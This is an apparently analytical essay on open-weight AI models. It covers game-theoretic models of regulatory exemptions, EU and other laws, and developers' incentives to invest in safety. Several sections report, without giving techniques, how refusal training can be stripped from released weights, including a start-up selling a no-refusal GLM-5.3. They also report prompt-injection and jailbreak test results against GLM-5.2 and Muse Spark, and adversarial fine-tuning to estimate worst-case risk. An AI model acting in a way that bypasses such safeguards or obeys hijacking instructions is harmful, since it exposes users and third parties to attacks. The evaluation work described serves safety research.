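The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a threshold θ and a penalty p. A model counts as open source if its openness is at least θ, and the developer pays p if it falls short.
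2. The companies agree on δ, the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model.
3. The developer chooses an openness ω between 0 (no release) and 1 (everything public, with no limits on use).
4. The specialist decides how much to improve the model.

The developer's payoff is

**(εω + δ(1 − ω))·α₁ − α₀ω − c·α₁(1 − ω) − p**

and p drops out once ω reaches θ. As the developer opens the model, it gives up its share δ of the revenue and gets a gain in reputation, ε, instead. The term α₀ω is the cost of preparing an open release, including documentation and managing safety risks. Running the model costs c per unit of capability, and more of that cost moves to the specialist as openness rises.

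The specialist's payoff is

**(1 − δ(1 − ω))·α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − c·α₁ω**

The middle term is the cost of adapting the model. Dividing by ω makes this cheap for an open model and nearly impossible for a closed one. The specialist earns most by choosing

**α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2**

### A worked example

Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01 and the model's capability is 1. The example keeps the share δ fixed, although in the full theory the companies agree on a new one when the rules change.

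If the developer keeps the model almost completely closed, the specialist can't improve it. The developer gets half the revenue, pays 0.01 to run the model, and is left with 0.49 − p.

If the threshold is 0.2, the developer can avoid the penalty by choosing an openness of exactly 0.2. The specialist then raises the capability to about 1.06. The developer earns 0.46 and spends 0.20 on preparing the release and about 0.01 on running the model, which leaves 0.25. It therefore complies if the penalty exceeds about 0.24.

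| Capability | Threshold | Payoff if closed | Payoff if it complies | Developer complies if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.49 − p | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.45 − p | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 − p | −0.12 | never |

In the last row, the developer would lose money by complying. It stays closed and pays the penalty as long as p is below 0.49. Above 0.49, it would lose money either way, so it withdraws the model.

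Qiu and colleagues' Proposition 3 gives a general formula for the break-even penalty:

**p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)·α₁**

For the first row, the formula gives 0.27, slightly more than 0.24. The proof uses the same final capability, α₁, whether or not the developer opens the model. But a specialist can't improve a closed model, so its capability should stay at 1. Using 1.06 overstates what the developer earns by staying closed, and therefore the penalty needed to change its decision.

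### Why stronger models are harder to open

The penalty must be more than five times as large to induce a developer to open a model with five times the capability. The developer gives up more revenue by opening the stronger model, and the specialist's improvement is 0.06 in both cases, so it adds proportionally less to the stronger model.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of preparing a release. At full openness that cost is α₀, which equals all the revenue the unimproved model could earn. Publishing a file and its documentation surely costs far less. Without this cost, the break-even penalty in the example would fall from 0.24 to 0.04 at capability 1, and from 1.31 to 0.31 at capability 5. Complying with the stricter threshold would earn the developer 0.38, so no penalty would drive it out of the market. Stronger models would still be harder to open, but the prediction that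 developers might withdraw looks much less secure.

Qiu and colleagues compare their results with data on real models, in which more capable models tend to be more closed. That comparison tests what developers do without regulation and provides little evidence of how they respond to an exemption. The data also list Google's Gemma 2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models as closed, although anyone can download their weights.

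### Mutual gain, transfer or loss

In the full theory, regulation can have three kinds of result.

The developer and the specialist can both gain from regulation if the initial model is weak. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, the model starts with a capability of 0.1. Without regulation, the developer keeps it closed and each company earns about 0.048. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the developer opens the model and the specialist improves its capability to 0.27. The developer then earns 0.058 and the specialist earns 0.109.

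The companies don't reach this result on their own because they agree on the revenue split before the developer chooses how open to be. Under regulation, they set the developer's share, δ, at 0.97. The developer collects that share only on the part of the model that stays closed, so it gets 39% of the revenue. Without a penalty, a developer with δ = 0.97 would earn more by closing the model (0.092), so the specialist would expect this and refuse the deal. With the penalty, closing would earn the developer only 0.042, so the specialist can trust it to open the model.

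A contract specifying how open the model must be would solve the same problem without regulation. Companies do negotiate such terms. For example, Moonshot's talks with cloud companies cover usage data as well as revenue. The case for mutual gain is therefore stronger where a developer has thousands of small users and could never negotiate with each one.

If the model is stronger, regulation can still lead the developer to open it, but the specialist gains while the developer loses. In the worked example with a threshold of 0.2, the developer's payoff falls from 0.49 to 0.25 and the specialist's rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Qiu and colleagues compare this to Meta's Llama models, which brought in little licence revenue but gave outsiders a cheap base for their own versions.

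The third result, a loss with no offsetting benefit, occurs when the penalty is too small for the threshold. The developer then pays the penalty and keeps the model closed. The developer also negotiates a larger share of the revenue, which leaves the specialist worse off too. Raising the threshold further only adds to the cost of enforcement.

In this third case, the money a closed developer spends to comply with the AI Act isn't entirely wasted. It goes toward documentation rather than a fine, and that documentation helps the authorities and the companies that build on the developer's model. The theory counts p only as a cost, so it makes ineffective incentives look worse than they are.

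### What the EU exemption is worth

The exemption saves a developer the cost of preparing two sets of documents and, if the developer is outside the EU, appointing a representative there. This saving does not include the Act's large fines, because a closed developer can avoid them by carrying out these duties.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) uses an earlier official estimate for high-risk AI systems to put the cost of technical documentation at €20,000–30,000. It adds about €330,000 for a quality management system. An early draft of the Act would have required such a system, but the final version doesn't require one for general-purpose models.

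A rough estimate is €100,000, counting €30,000 for each of the two sets of documents and an assumed €40,000 for a representative. The Future Society's full €360,000 can serve as a high estimate. The group wanted stricter rules and so had a reason to find low costs, but it also used San Francisco salaries and other assumptions that raise them.

The table compares both amounts with the cost of the chips, other hardware and energy for training. The Future Society's figures start at 10²⁴ operations, and the first row extends them downwards in proportion.

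| Training operations | Hardware and energy | €100,000 as a share | €360,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | €1.9 million | 5% | 19% |
| 10²⁴ | €19 million | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 10²⁵ | €193 million | 0.05% | 0.2% |

Chips have improved since 2023, and companies can reuse them for other models, so the true cost of training is probably lower and the shares somewhat higher. Even so, the exemption is a serious saving only for models near the bottom of the Act's range.

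The saving is smaller still for a developer that also sells closed models in the EU. Google has to document Gemini whatever it does with Gemma, so it already has the staff and procedures. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, includes a standard documentation form, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Filling in the form for a second model should take less work than for the first.

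Developers may care more about secrecy than about the cost of paperwork, since the documents describe how they trained and tested the model. But the Act protects trade secrets in what developers give to other companies, and the authorities must keep what they receive confidential, as the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out. Secrecy therefore increases p, though probably not enough to persuade a developer to publish the model.

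For systemic-risk models, p is zero because their developers have the same duties whether or not the weights are public. These duties are also the most expensive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the Code's safety and security chapter goes far beyond the industry's current practice. A developer can avoid that work by training a model small enough to stay out of the systemic-risk category.

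The exemption can therefore affect only smaller models, which Google, Meta and Alibaba often give away for commercial reasons anyway. Even among these, €100,000 could plausibly change the decision only for a model that would earn very little if it were closed or released under a restrictive licence.

### Adjusting the licence to qualify

A developer that already publishes its weights faces an easier choice than the one in Qiu and colleagues' theory, because it can qualify for an exemption by changing its licence, without publishing anything new. Whether the change is profitable depends on how much the developer earns from the clause that disqualifies it.

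If a small model's licence requires a 20% royalty from large hosts, and those hosts will sell €250,000 of access over the model's life, the clause earns €50,000. Dropping the clause saves €100,000 of paperwork, so it is the better choice. The royalty equals the saving at €500,000 of sales, and above that the developer should keep the clause and write the documents.

The exemption hardly affects the release decision for a popular model. In the earlier royalty example, the developer did better without the royalty if it could make more than 60 cents from each dollar of sales that the royalty drove away. A saving of €360,000, or roughly $400,000, would lower that threshold to 59 cents.

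Developers could earn income in other ways that the European Commission accepts, such as selling premium versions. Moonshot could drop K3's revenue threshold and sell a version with extra features instead. But it could already sell that version and collect royalties as well, so dropping the threshold would gain it new premium customers only if wider use of the free model brought them in.

Selling services to hosts is more promising. Moonshot helped some hosts run K3 on release day, and a host might pay for early technical help even if the licence let it use the weights for free. Hosts could decline the help, so the fee would probably count as payment for an optional service. The developer would collect less than with a compulsory royalty, because a competent host could wait a few days and work out for itself how to run the model.

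These changes would make the licence less restrictive without making many more weights public. The exemption can therefore promote open-source licences with almost no effect on which developers keep their models closed.

### Other laws use different triggers

Several other laws treat developers differently according to how they supply or sell software, and they don't all reward the same behaviour.

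| Law | What brings a developer under it | Effect of publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial supply of software that users run themselves | May add duties |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Commercial supply of software, installed or remote | Little or none for a company |
| California and New York frontier AI laws | Annual revenue above $500 million | None directly |
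| China's draft export controls | Transfer of listed AI technology abroad | Lighter controls or none |

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and serious incidents since September 11, 2026, and most other duties start in December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers will have to assess risks, test their products regularly and deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to stop using the product sooner.

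Software that runs on the supplier's machines usually falls outside this law. According to the Commission's July 2026 guidance, quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, being "merely accessed by the user" does not by itself make software a covered product. A developer that sells a closed model through an API may therefore have no duties under the law, while one that supplies weights for customers to run could have several. A developer that released the weights of four models a year could eventually have to support 20 models at once. This incentive to keep models closed is the opposite of the AI Act's.

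The difference between open and closed developers may be smaller in practice. It isn't clear whether a file of weights counts as software under the Cyber Resilience Act, and Orrick notes that the Commission may issue guidance on how the law fits with the AI Act. Closed developers also supply desktop and phone apps. If an app can't work without a model on the developer's servers, that part of the service can count as part of the product.

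According to the European Commission, the law doesn't treat free and open-source software as a commercial product if nobody monetises it, and organisations that support such projects have lighter duties and face no fines. Orrick says that a company using an open core model can offer a free "community version" almost identical to its paid one and have only the lighter duties for the free version. inno3 had described this as a grey area.

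Orrick reports that free software can count as commercial if its supplier uses it to monetise other products or services, though an option to buy support isn't enough. An open model that steers its users towards the developer's paid cloud might therefore count as commercial, even though the AI Act's exemption would allow it. Models with hosting clauses, such as K3, probably don't qualify as open source because the licence has to grant everyone full rights.

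The Product Liability Directive lets consumers claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. The text on Lexaris shows that it covers both installed software and software used over the internet, so a developer can't avoid the directive by keeping the model on its own machines. EU countries must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after December 8 that year, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

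The EU's new Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity (European Parliament, *New Product Liability Directive*). This helps volunteers and perhaps universities, but a company that releases a model to promote its paid services would struggle to show that the release was unrelated to its business. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial (IAPP, *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, 2024). Frontier developers can therefore expect much the same liability rules for open and closed models.

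Laws in California and New York require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Giving a model away wouldn't bring Meta's or Amazon's annual revenue below the $500 million threshold. Z.ai earned about $142 million in the first half of 2026, so it would stay below the threshold for the year unless its revenue more than doubled in the second half. A closed developer with the same revenue would be treated the same way. Developers of open models may benefit more often because releasing weights limits what they can charge, but no sensible company would give up a large part of its revenue to avoid publishing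 a safety framework.

China's draft export controls could matter more to the release decision. On October 16, 2026, the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover restricted models that companies deploy abroad, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

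Suppose Z.ai wants to install a model on a foreign customer's machines. It may need an export licence if the weights are private, but making them public first may remove that requirement. Here p is the profit from foreign installations that the developer might lose or delay if it kept the weights private, which could be far more than €100,000. But a developer that sells only through an API has no such profit to lose, and most of Z.ai's revenue now comes from its API.

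The draft exempts published models, but if a new open release itself needs a licence, even a simplified one, the government could delay or refuse it. Until the final list takes effect, developers must also register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese developers could then release fewer of their strongest models.

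The United States briefly adopted a similar exemption. In January 2025 it introduced export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted published weights, as inno3 describes. The government abandoned the rule that May, before developers had to comply with most of it.

### Have developers responded?

There is little sign that the EU exemption has changed what developers release. In the year and a half after the Commission published its guidelines, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Mistral all switched from licences that would pass or probably pass the EU test to ones that fail or probably fail it. Mistral did so in October 2026, two months after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

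The licence changes show that the present exemption hasn't stopped developers from charging hosts. But the models were mostly large, and if they are in the systemic-risk category, their developers had no exemption to lose. The changes therefore don't show that developers would ignore a larger benefit.

Smaller models fit the exemption better, and Google, Meta and Z.ai all released small models under Apache 2.0 or MIT in 2026. But developers also earn less from restrictive terms on small models, which would explain the permissive licences even without the exemption. Google said it moved Gemma to Apache 2.0 because the licence's terms are familiar.

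A developer that licenses a model differently inside and outside the EU provides clearer evidence, because its costs and competitors are much the same in both places. Meta did this with Llama 3.2 in 2024. The licence barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using the versions that could process images, but let them use the text-only versions. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation and complained mainly about data protection rules on training with Europeans' data. Those rules have no exemption for open weights, so Meta could avoid the legal risk only by releasing less.

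## Open release and the incentive to invest in safety

Releasing weights may also weaken a developer's reasons to make its models safe. Safety investment means what a developer spends on testing, safeguards, security and staff to reduce harm from its models. A developer that cared only about profit would pay for a safety measure when

**v + ρ·h + f > s**

where s is the cost of the measure and v the extra profit from customers who want it. The harm it prevents is h, and ρ is the share of that harm that would otherwise cost the developer money, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Any legal penalty it avoids is f. The public benefits from every measure that prevents more harm than it costs, so a developer with a small ρ spends too little on safety even if its models are closed.

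The argument that developers of open models spend less still has four premises:

1. Profits from a model pay for safety work, and release reduces those profits.
2. Some safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, so they are worth little once anyone can download it.
3. Harm from an open model falls on other people, who can rarely trace it back to the developer.
4. Legal exemptions for open models remove pressure that closed developers still face.

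Losing control lowers h, the difficulty of tracing harm lowers ρ, and exemptions lower f. Lower profits don't change the comparison, but they can leave a developer unable to afford s.

Frontier developers don't appear to publish what they spend on safety, so the evidence is mostly what they and outside testers disclose. This is a poor substitute for spending figures, because a developer can do careful work and say little about it, or publish a long report on inexpensive tests. Comparing two releases by the same company is most useful, because different companies also differ in budget and country.

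### Who can pay for safety work

Z.ai's gross profit covered only 12% of its research and development spending in the first half of 2026, so its safety work competes with the next model for investors' money. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) say it is uncertain whether Chinese developers' ways of earning money from open models will last. A developer that might run out of money has a reason to cut work its customers won't miss, which can include safety work.

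Companies that sell complements don't have this problem. Alibaba can fund safety work with revenue from its online shops and cloud business, and Meta can use its advertising revenue. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a rough check on whether they do. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in July 2026, using public material and a voluntary company survey. The table adds whether each company's flagship model had open weights in December.

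| Developer | Flagship | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | Closed | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | Open | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba | Open | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | Closed | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
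| DeepSeek | Open | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Open | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five companies with closed flagship models score 1.78 on average, compared with 0.64 for the four with open ones. Most of the difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also have the best models and far more money than Mistral or Z.ai. Without those three, the closed average falls to about 1.0 and covers only two companies, one of which scored below Z.ai.

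Alibaba and Z.ai make a better comparison for judging whether a company's finances affect its safety work. Both are Chinese and release the weights of their flagship models, but Alibaba is a large, established business while Z.ai makes heavy losses. Their safety scores are almost identical. Profits from other products may allow a company to spend more on safety, but they don't seem to have led Alibaba to do so, at least not in a way the reviewers could see.

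Revenue from closed models doesn't guarantee safety investment either. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have replaced it. Closed developers compete with each other, so one that pauses alone loses customers to the others.

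Ten of the index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, which is a different kind of openness from releasing weights. A company that publishes little also gives reviewers little evidence for grading the other indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

### Safeguards that a download leaves behind

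A closed developer can use software to block dangerous requests to its model, and it can watch for customers who keep trying and close their accounts. Released weights don't include these protections, and a host that adds its own filters can also turn them off. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, but people who have the weights can undo that training.

In a hypothetical example, a monitoring team costs $10 million a year and prevents $100 million of harm a year on the developer's own service. If the developer would have borne 15% of that harm, the team saves it $15 million, more than the team costs. If the developer then releases the weights, and the people responsible for three-quarters of the harm move to machines it can't monitor, the team prevents only $25 million of harm and saves the developer $3.75 million. A developer that cared only about profit would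 then disband the team.

A developer can have more reason to test an open model before release, because it can't withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw that would cost its developer $5 million for every month people use the model. If the model is closed, the developer notices the flaw after two months and withdraws the model, so the expected loss is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. If the model is open, people keep using copies for two years, so the expected loss is 10% of $120 million, or $12 million. A $3 million test that reliably finds the flaw is worth paying for only if the model is open.

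That result depends on the developer bearing the same monthly cost in both cases. If harm from other people's copies cost it only a tenth as much, the expected loss would be $1.2 million and the test would no longer pay for itself. Irreversibility therefore makes testing more valuable to the public, but not necessarily to the developer. All four companies in the safety index with open flagship models got an F for risk assessment, which suggests that irreversibility has not led them to test more, or at least to publish more of their tests.

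Refusal training may also give the least protection in the largest open models, where protection matters most. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with versions whose safeguards they had removed. The difference in dangerous capabilities grew with model size. Removing the safeguards from a small model adds little potential for harm, but the open models that now compete with flagship closed models are far larger than most of those in the study.

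#### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did pay for testing that it would have had less reason to do for a closed model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They wanted to find out how capable a skilled attacker could make the model, since refusals in the released version would not stop someone able to retrain it.

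Even these versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" capability level in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss did not reach that level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

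The result was favourable, so it can't show what OpenAI would have done with an unfavourable one. The researchers also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Still, the test addressed the right danger. Checking only how the original model responds to harmful requests would have cost less but revealed much less about the risks of an open release.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make open models as a whole much more dangerous in biology. On most of its tests, another open model already scored about as well or better. Asking this makes sense for one developer, because withholding a model achieves little if an equivalent is already openly available. But if every developer asks the same question, each can release a model slightly more dangerous than the last and correctly describe the increase as small, even though ten such increases could add up to a large one.

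OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* says that businesses that use the models may sometimes need to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's services. A bank will probably add them when it builds a customer service tool, but someone planning an attack will leave them out.

#### Meta's closed and open versions of Muse Spark

When Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, it published a report of more than 150 pages on the model's risks. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards and "moderate or lower" afterwards. Meta relied on three kinds of safeguard: refusals, ways to detect and deter people who persistently tried to misuse the model, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. Only refusals can survive in a downloaded copy, and users can remove them.

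Muse Spark refused 98% of one set of biological requests, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. But Meta measured this on the complete service in its apps, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often the model would have refused if run from the weights alone.

Meta released Muse Spark Open in October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the model is version 1.2, as Lambert had guessed, and announces tools for training it further. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and said that the model met the release thresholds in the company's risk framework. Open release therefore led Meta to do more safety training, but also to give up control over two other safeguards.

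How Meta got from "high risk" to an acceptable open model is unclear. The extra training may have made up for the missing monitoring. Meta's model may also have added less harm because other free models were available. In the April report, one unnamed open model scored about as well as Muse Spark on two of three tests related to chemical and biological threats. The thresholds could have changed too, since Meta used a framework with a different name in October. Meta didn't say in its announcement whether anyone had retrained the model for misuse and tested the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

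Meta was slower to disclose its evaluations for the open release. It published a model card on release day but described the full evaluation report as "available soon". It had published full reports for the closed Muse Spark in April and for its successor in the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. Meta has promised that such reports will explain its deployment decisions and "where our evaluations fell short". That information would be most useful before an open release, because the weights cannot be withdrawn afterward.

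### Harm to other people

A person harmed by a closed model can at least identify the company that ran it, and that company may have a record of what happened. An attacker using an open model may have altered the weights, run them on a rented machine and kept no records, so the victim may never learn which model was involved.

If developers respond to their own costs, they should do more to protect customers than to protect strangers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found roughly that pattern in an open model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so the results exclude any protection that Z.ai's service adds.

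CAISI first tested whether instructions hidden in an email or document could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked for a user. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks designed specifically for it better than other open models did, though not as well as closed American models. A hijacked assistant harms the customer, and businesses won't pay for one that leaks their files.

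GLM-5.2 did less to protect other people. It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai's customers have little reason to care about either result, and some security researchers would prefer a model that refuses less.

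In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This result is starker than CAISI's, but the two are compatible if SaferAI's tasks were more like CAISI's step-by-step tasks than its openly malicious requests.

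Muse Spark had nearly the opposite strengths. It was very good at refusing dangerous requests but worse than its competitors at resisting hidden instructions. On one test, attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against it and at most 3% against three other closed models. Meta launched it in consumer apps, where it couldn't yet use people's connected tools, so hijacking was a minor danger. But a scandal over an app helping someone make a weapon would have hurt Meta badly. Both companies seem to have protected themselves best against the failures that would have harmed them most.

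CAISI's comparison isn't neutral, because CAISI is part of the US government, which sees Chinese developers as rivals, and it tested the American models with the filters their developers add. Including the filters is a fair way to test what the public can get, but it shows less about how hard each company worked on the model itself.

#### Reputation, liability and large customers

A serious incident could still hurt developers of open models financially. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, and investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026. If an incident reduced that value by 1%, shareholders would lose $650 million, about six times the company's 2025 revenue. Z.ai also hopes to sell more shares in Shanghai, which gives it another reason to avoid bad news.

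It is less certain whether users avoid models with weak safeguards. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack and jailbreak than American ones. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January of that year, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. This growth shows that a model can spread quickly without strong safeguards. It doesn't show that users knew of CAISI's findings and downloaded the models anyway, because most of it must have come before the findings were published.

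Large customers can apply more pressure. TechCentral reported in October 2026 that US federal agencies could no longer use DeepSeek. Losing a government as a customer is expensive, but the threat encourages a developer to work on safety only if that work would win the customer back. If the US government objects mainly because DeepSeek is Chinese, making its models better at refusing harmful requests won't help.

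The EU's new liability rules will treat commercial developers much the same whether their models are open or closed. Open weights could still make a claim harder to win, because a developer can argue that its model was safe when released and that whoever altered it created the defect. The rules don't apply yet, so no court has considered that argument under them.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai released the weights of both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so it is possible to see what changed when a model became more dangerous. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model, in August. It attributes the improvement entirely to later training and says in its GLM-5.3 model card that cyber capability grew "faster than we expected". On a set of 869 hacking tasks with a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 105, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2 and 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6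 Sol.

Z.ai responded by delaying the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It shared the model with selected partners first and planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. One observer told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. The new licence also added the security review for very large hosts.

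Z.ai also used the model to look for flaws in other people's software. It had found 2,436 in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). According to noze, Z.ai's public register classed 1,097 of them as critical or high severity on August 18. Z.ai had published details of 53 and was keeping details of the other 2,383 secret for now, which normally gives maintainers time to write a fix.

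This work is hard to reconcile with the idea that open developers ignore harm to strangers, since Z.ai earns nothing directly when a volunteer project repairs its code. But finding thousands of flaws also advertises the model's abilities, and the published totals don't show how many of those flaws maintainers had fixed before anyone could download the model.

Z.ai's two-week delay was also less of a sacrifice than it sounds. RedMonk found that Chinese developers usually post weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, and Moonshot had waited 11 days with Kimi K3. Until the weights are posted, the developer is the only company selling access to the model, so Z.ai had a commercial reason to wait, although it did spend some of that time on safety.

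OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting software flaws, and can keep that requirement in place indefinitely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with Z.ai's temporary restrictions. Once the weights were public, limiting access to Z.ai's own service couldn't stop anyone from running the model elsewhere. By early September, a start-up was selling a version of GLM-5.3 modified not to refuse requests (SUN MEDIA, *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型*, 2026).

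Anthropic later compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided was too dangerous to release publicly. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that capable open models are hard to control, so it had an interest in this result.

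If the result is right, Anthropic and Z.ai treated similar capabilities very differently, but their circumstances also differed. Anthropic decided five months earlier, when few defenders had prepared for such a model, and it could still earn money by giving selected partners access. Z.ai was selling to developers who expected open weights.

Moonshot did less in public than Z.ai. Four days before it released K3's weights, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks and that it was much weaker than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts.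 Moonshot kept to its planned release date, and K3's lower capability gave it a reason to, since weaker models do less harm without safeguards.

### Exemptions for open models

The EU exemption gives developers very little freedom to neglect safety. It removes documentation duties, and Constantin points out that it doesn't cover frontier models. Kitson links the release of Muse Spark Open to the exemption, but the model's licence requires large hosts to get permission, so it wouldn't qualify even if it were below the systemic-risk threshold.

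Documentation requirements can still affect safety indirectly. A developer that must describe its tests to the authorities has a reason to test more thoroughly. If a model is exempt, companies that build products on it may have to find out for themselves what its developer already knew about the model.

The United States exempts open models more broadly, but its rules are weaker. SUN MEDIA reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for safety checks before major developers release new models. The framework doesn't cover open models, and no federal policy requires any developer to build in particular safeguards. Because the framework is voluntary, exempting open models removes an expectation more than a duty. Yet open models most need checking in advance, since their developers can't withdraw them after release.

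Companies may also refuse voluntary commitments regardless of how they release their models. Meta releases open models and sells closed ones in the EU, but it hasn't signed the EU's Code of Practice. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of rules for open models in several countries, found large differences in developers' safety practices and no widely adopted standard for responsible release.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

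Governments that exempt the developer of an open model may still regulate the companies that build products with it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a rule aimed only at those companies can make the final product less safe than no rule at all.

Their theory has the same two companies as Qiu and colleagues' theory of openness: a developer with a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular field. In the simplest version, the only thing they decide is how safe to make the product. The game has five steps:

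1. A regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The companies agree on δ, the developer's share of the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level β₀, or drops out.
4. The specialist raises it to β₁, or drops out.
5. The companies share the revenue, which rises with β₁ because customers pay more for a safer product.

Their payoffs are

**developer: δ·r·β₁ − c₀·β₀²**

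**specialist: (1 − δ)·r·β₁ − c₁·(β₁ − β₀)²**

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each company. Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the one before.

Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1. The values in the table come from their formulas, on the assumption that the companies split revenue equally.

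| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

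Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each contribute 0.25 to safety. If the developer contributed nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer would lose revenue. With a minimum of 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 to sell anything and still makes a tiny profit. The specialist has no reason to go further, so the product ends up slightly less safe than it would without the rule, and the developer earns more.

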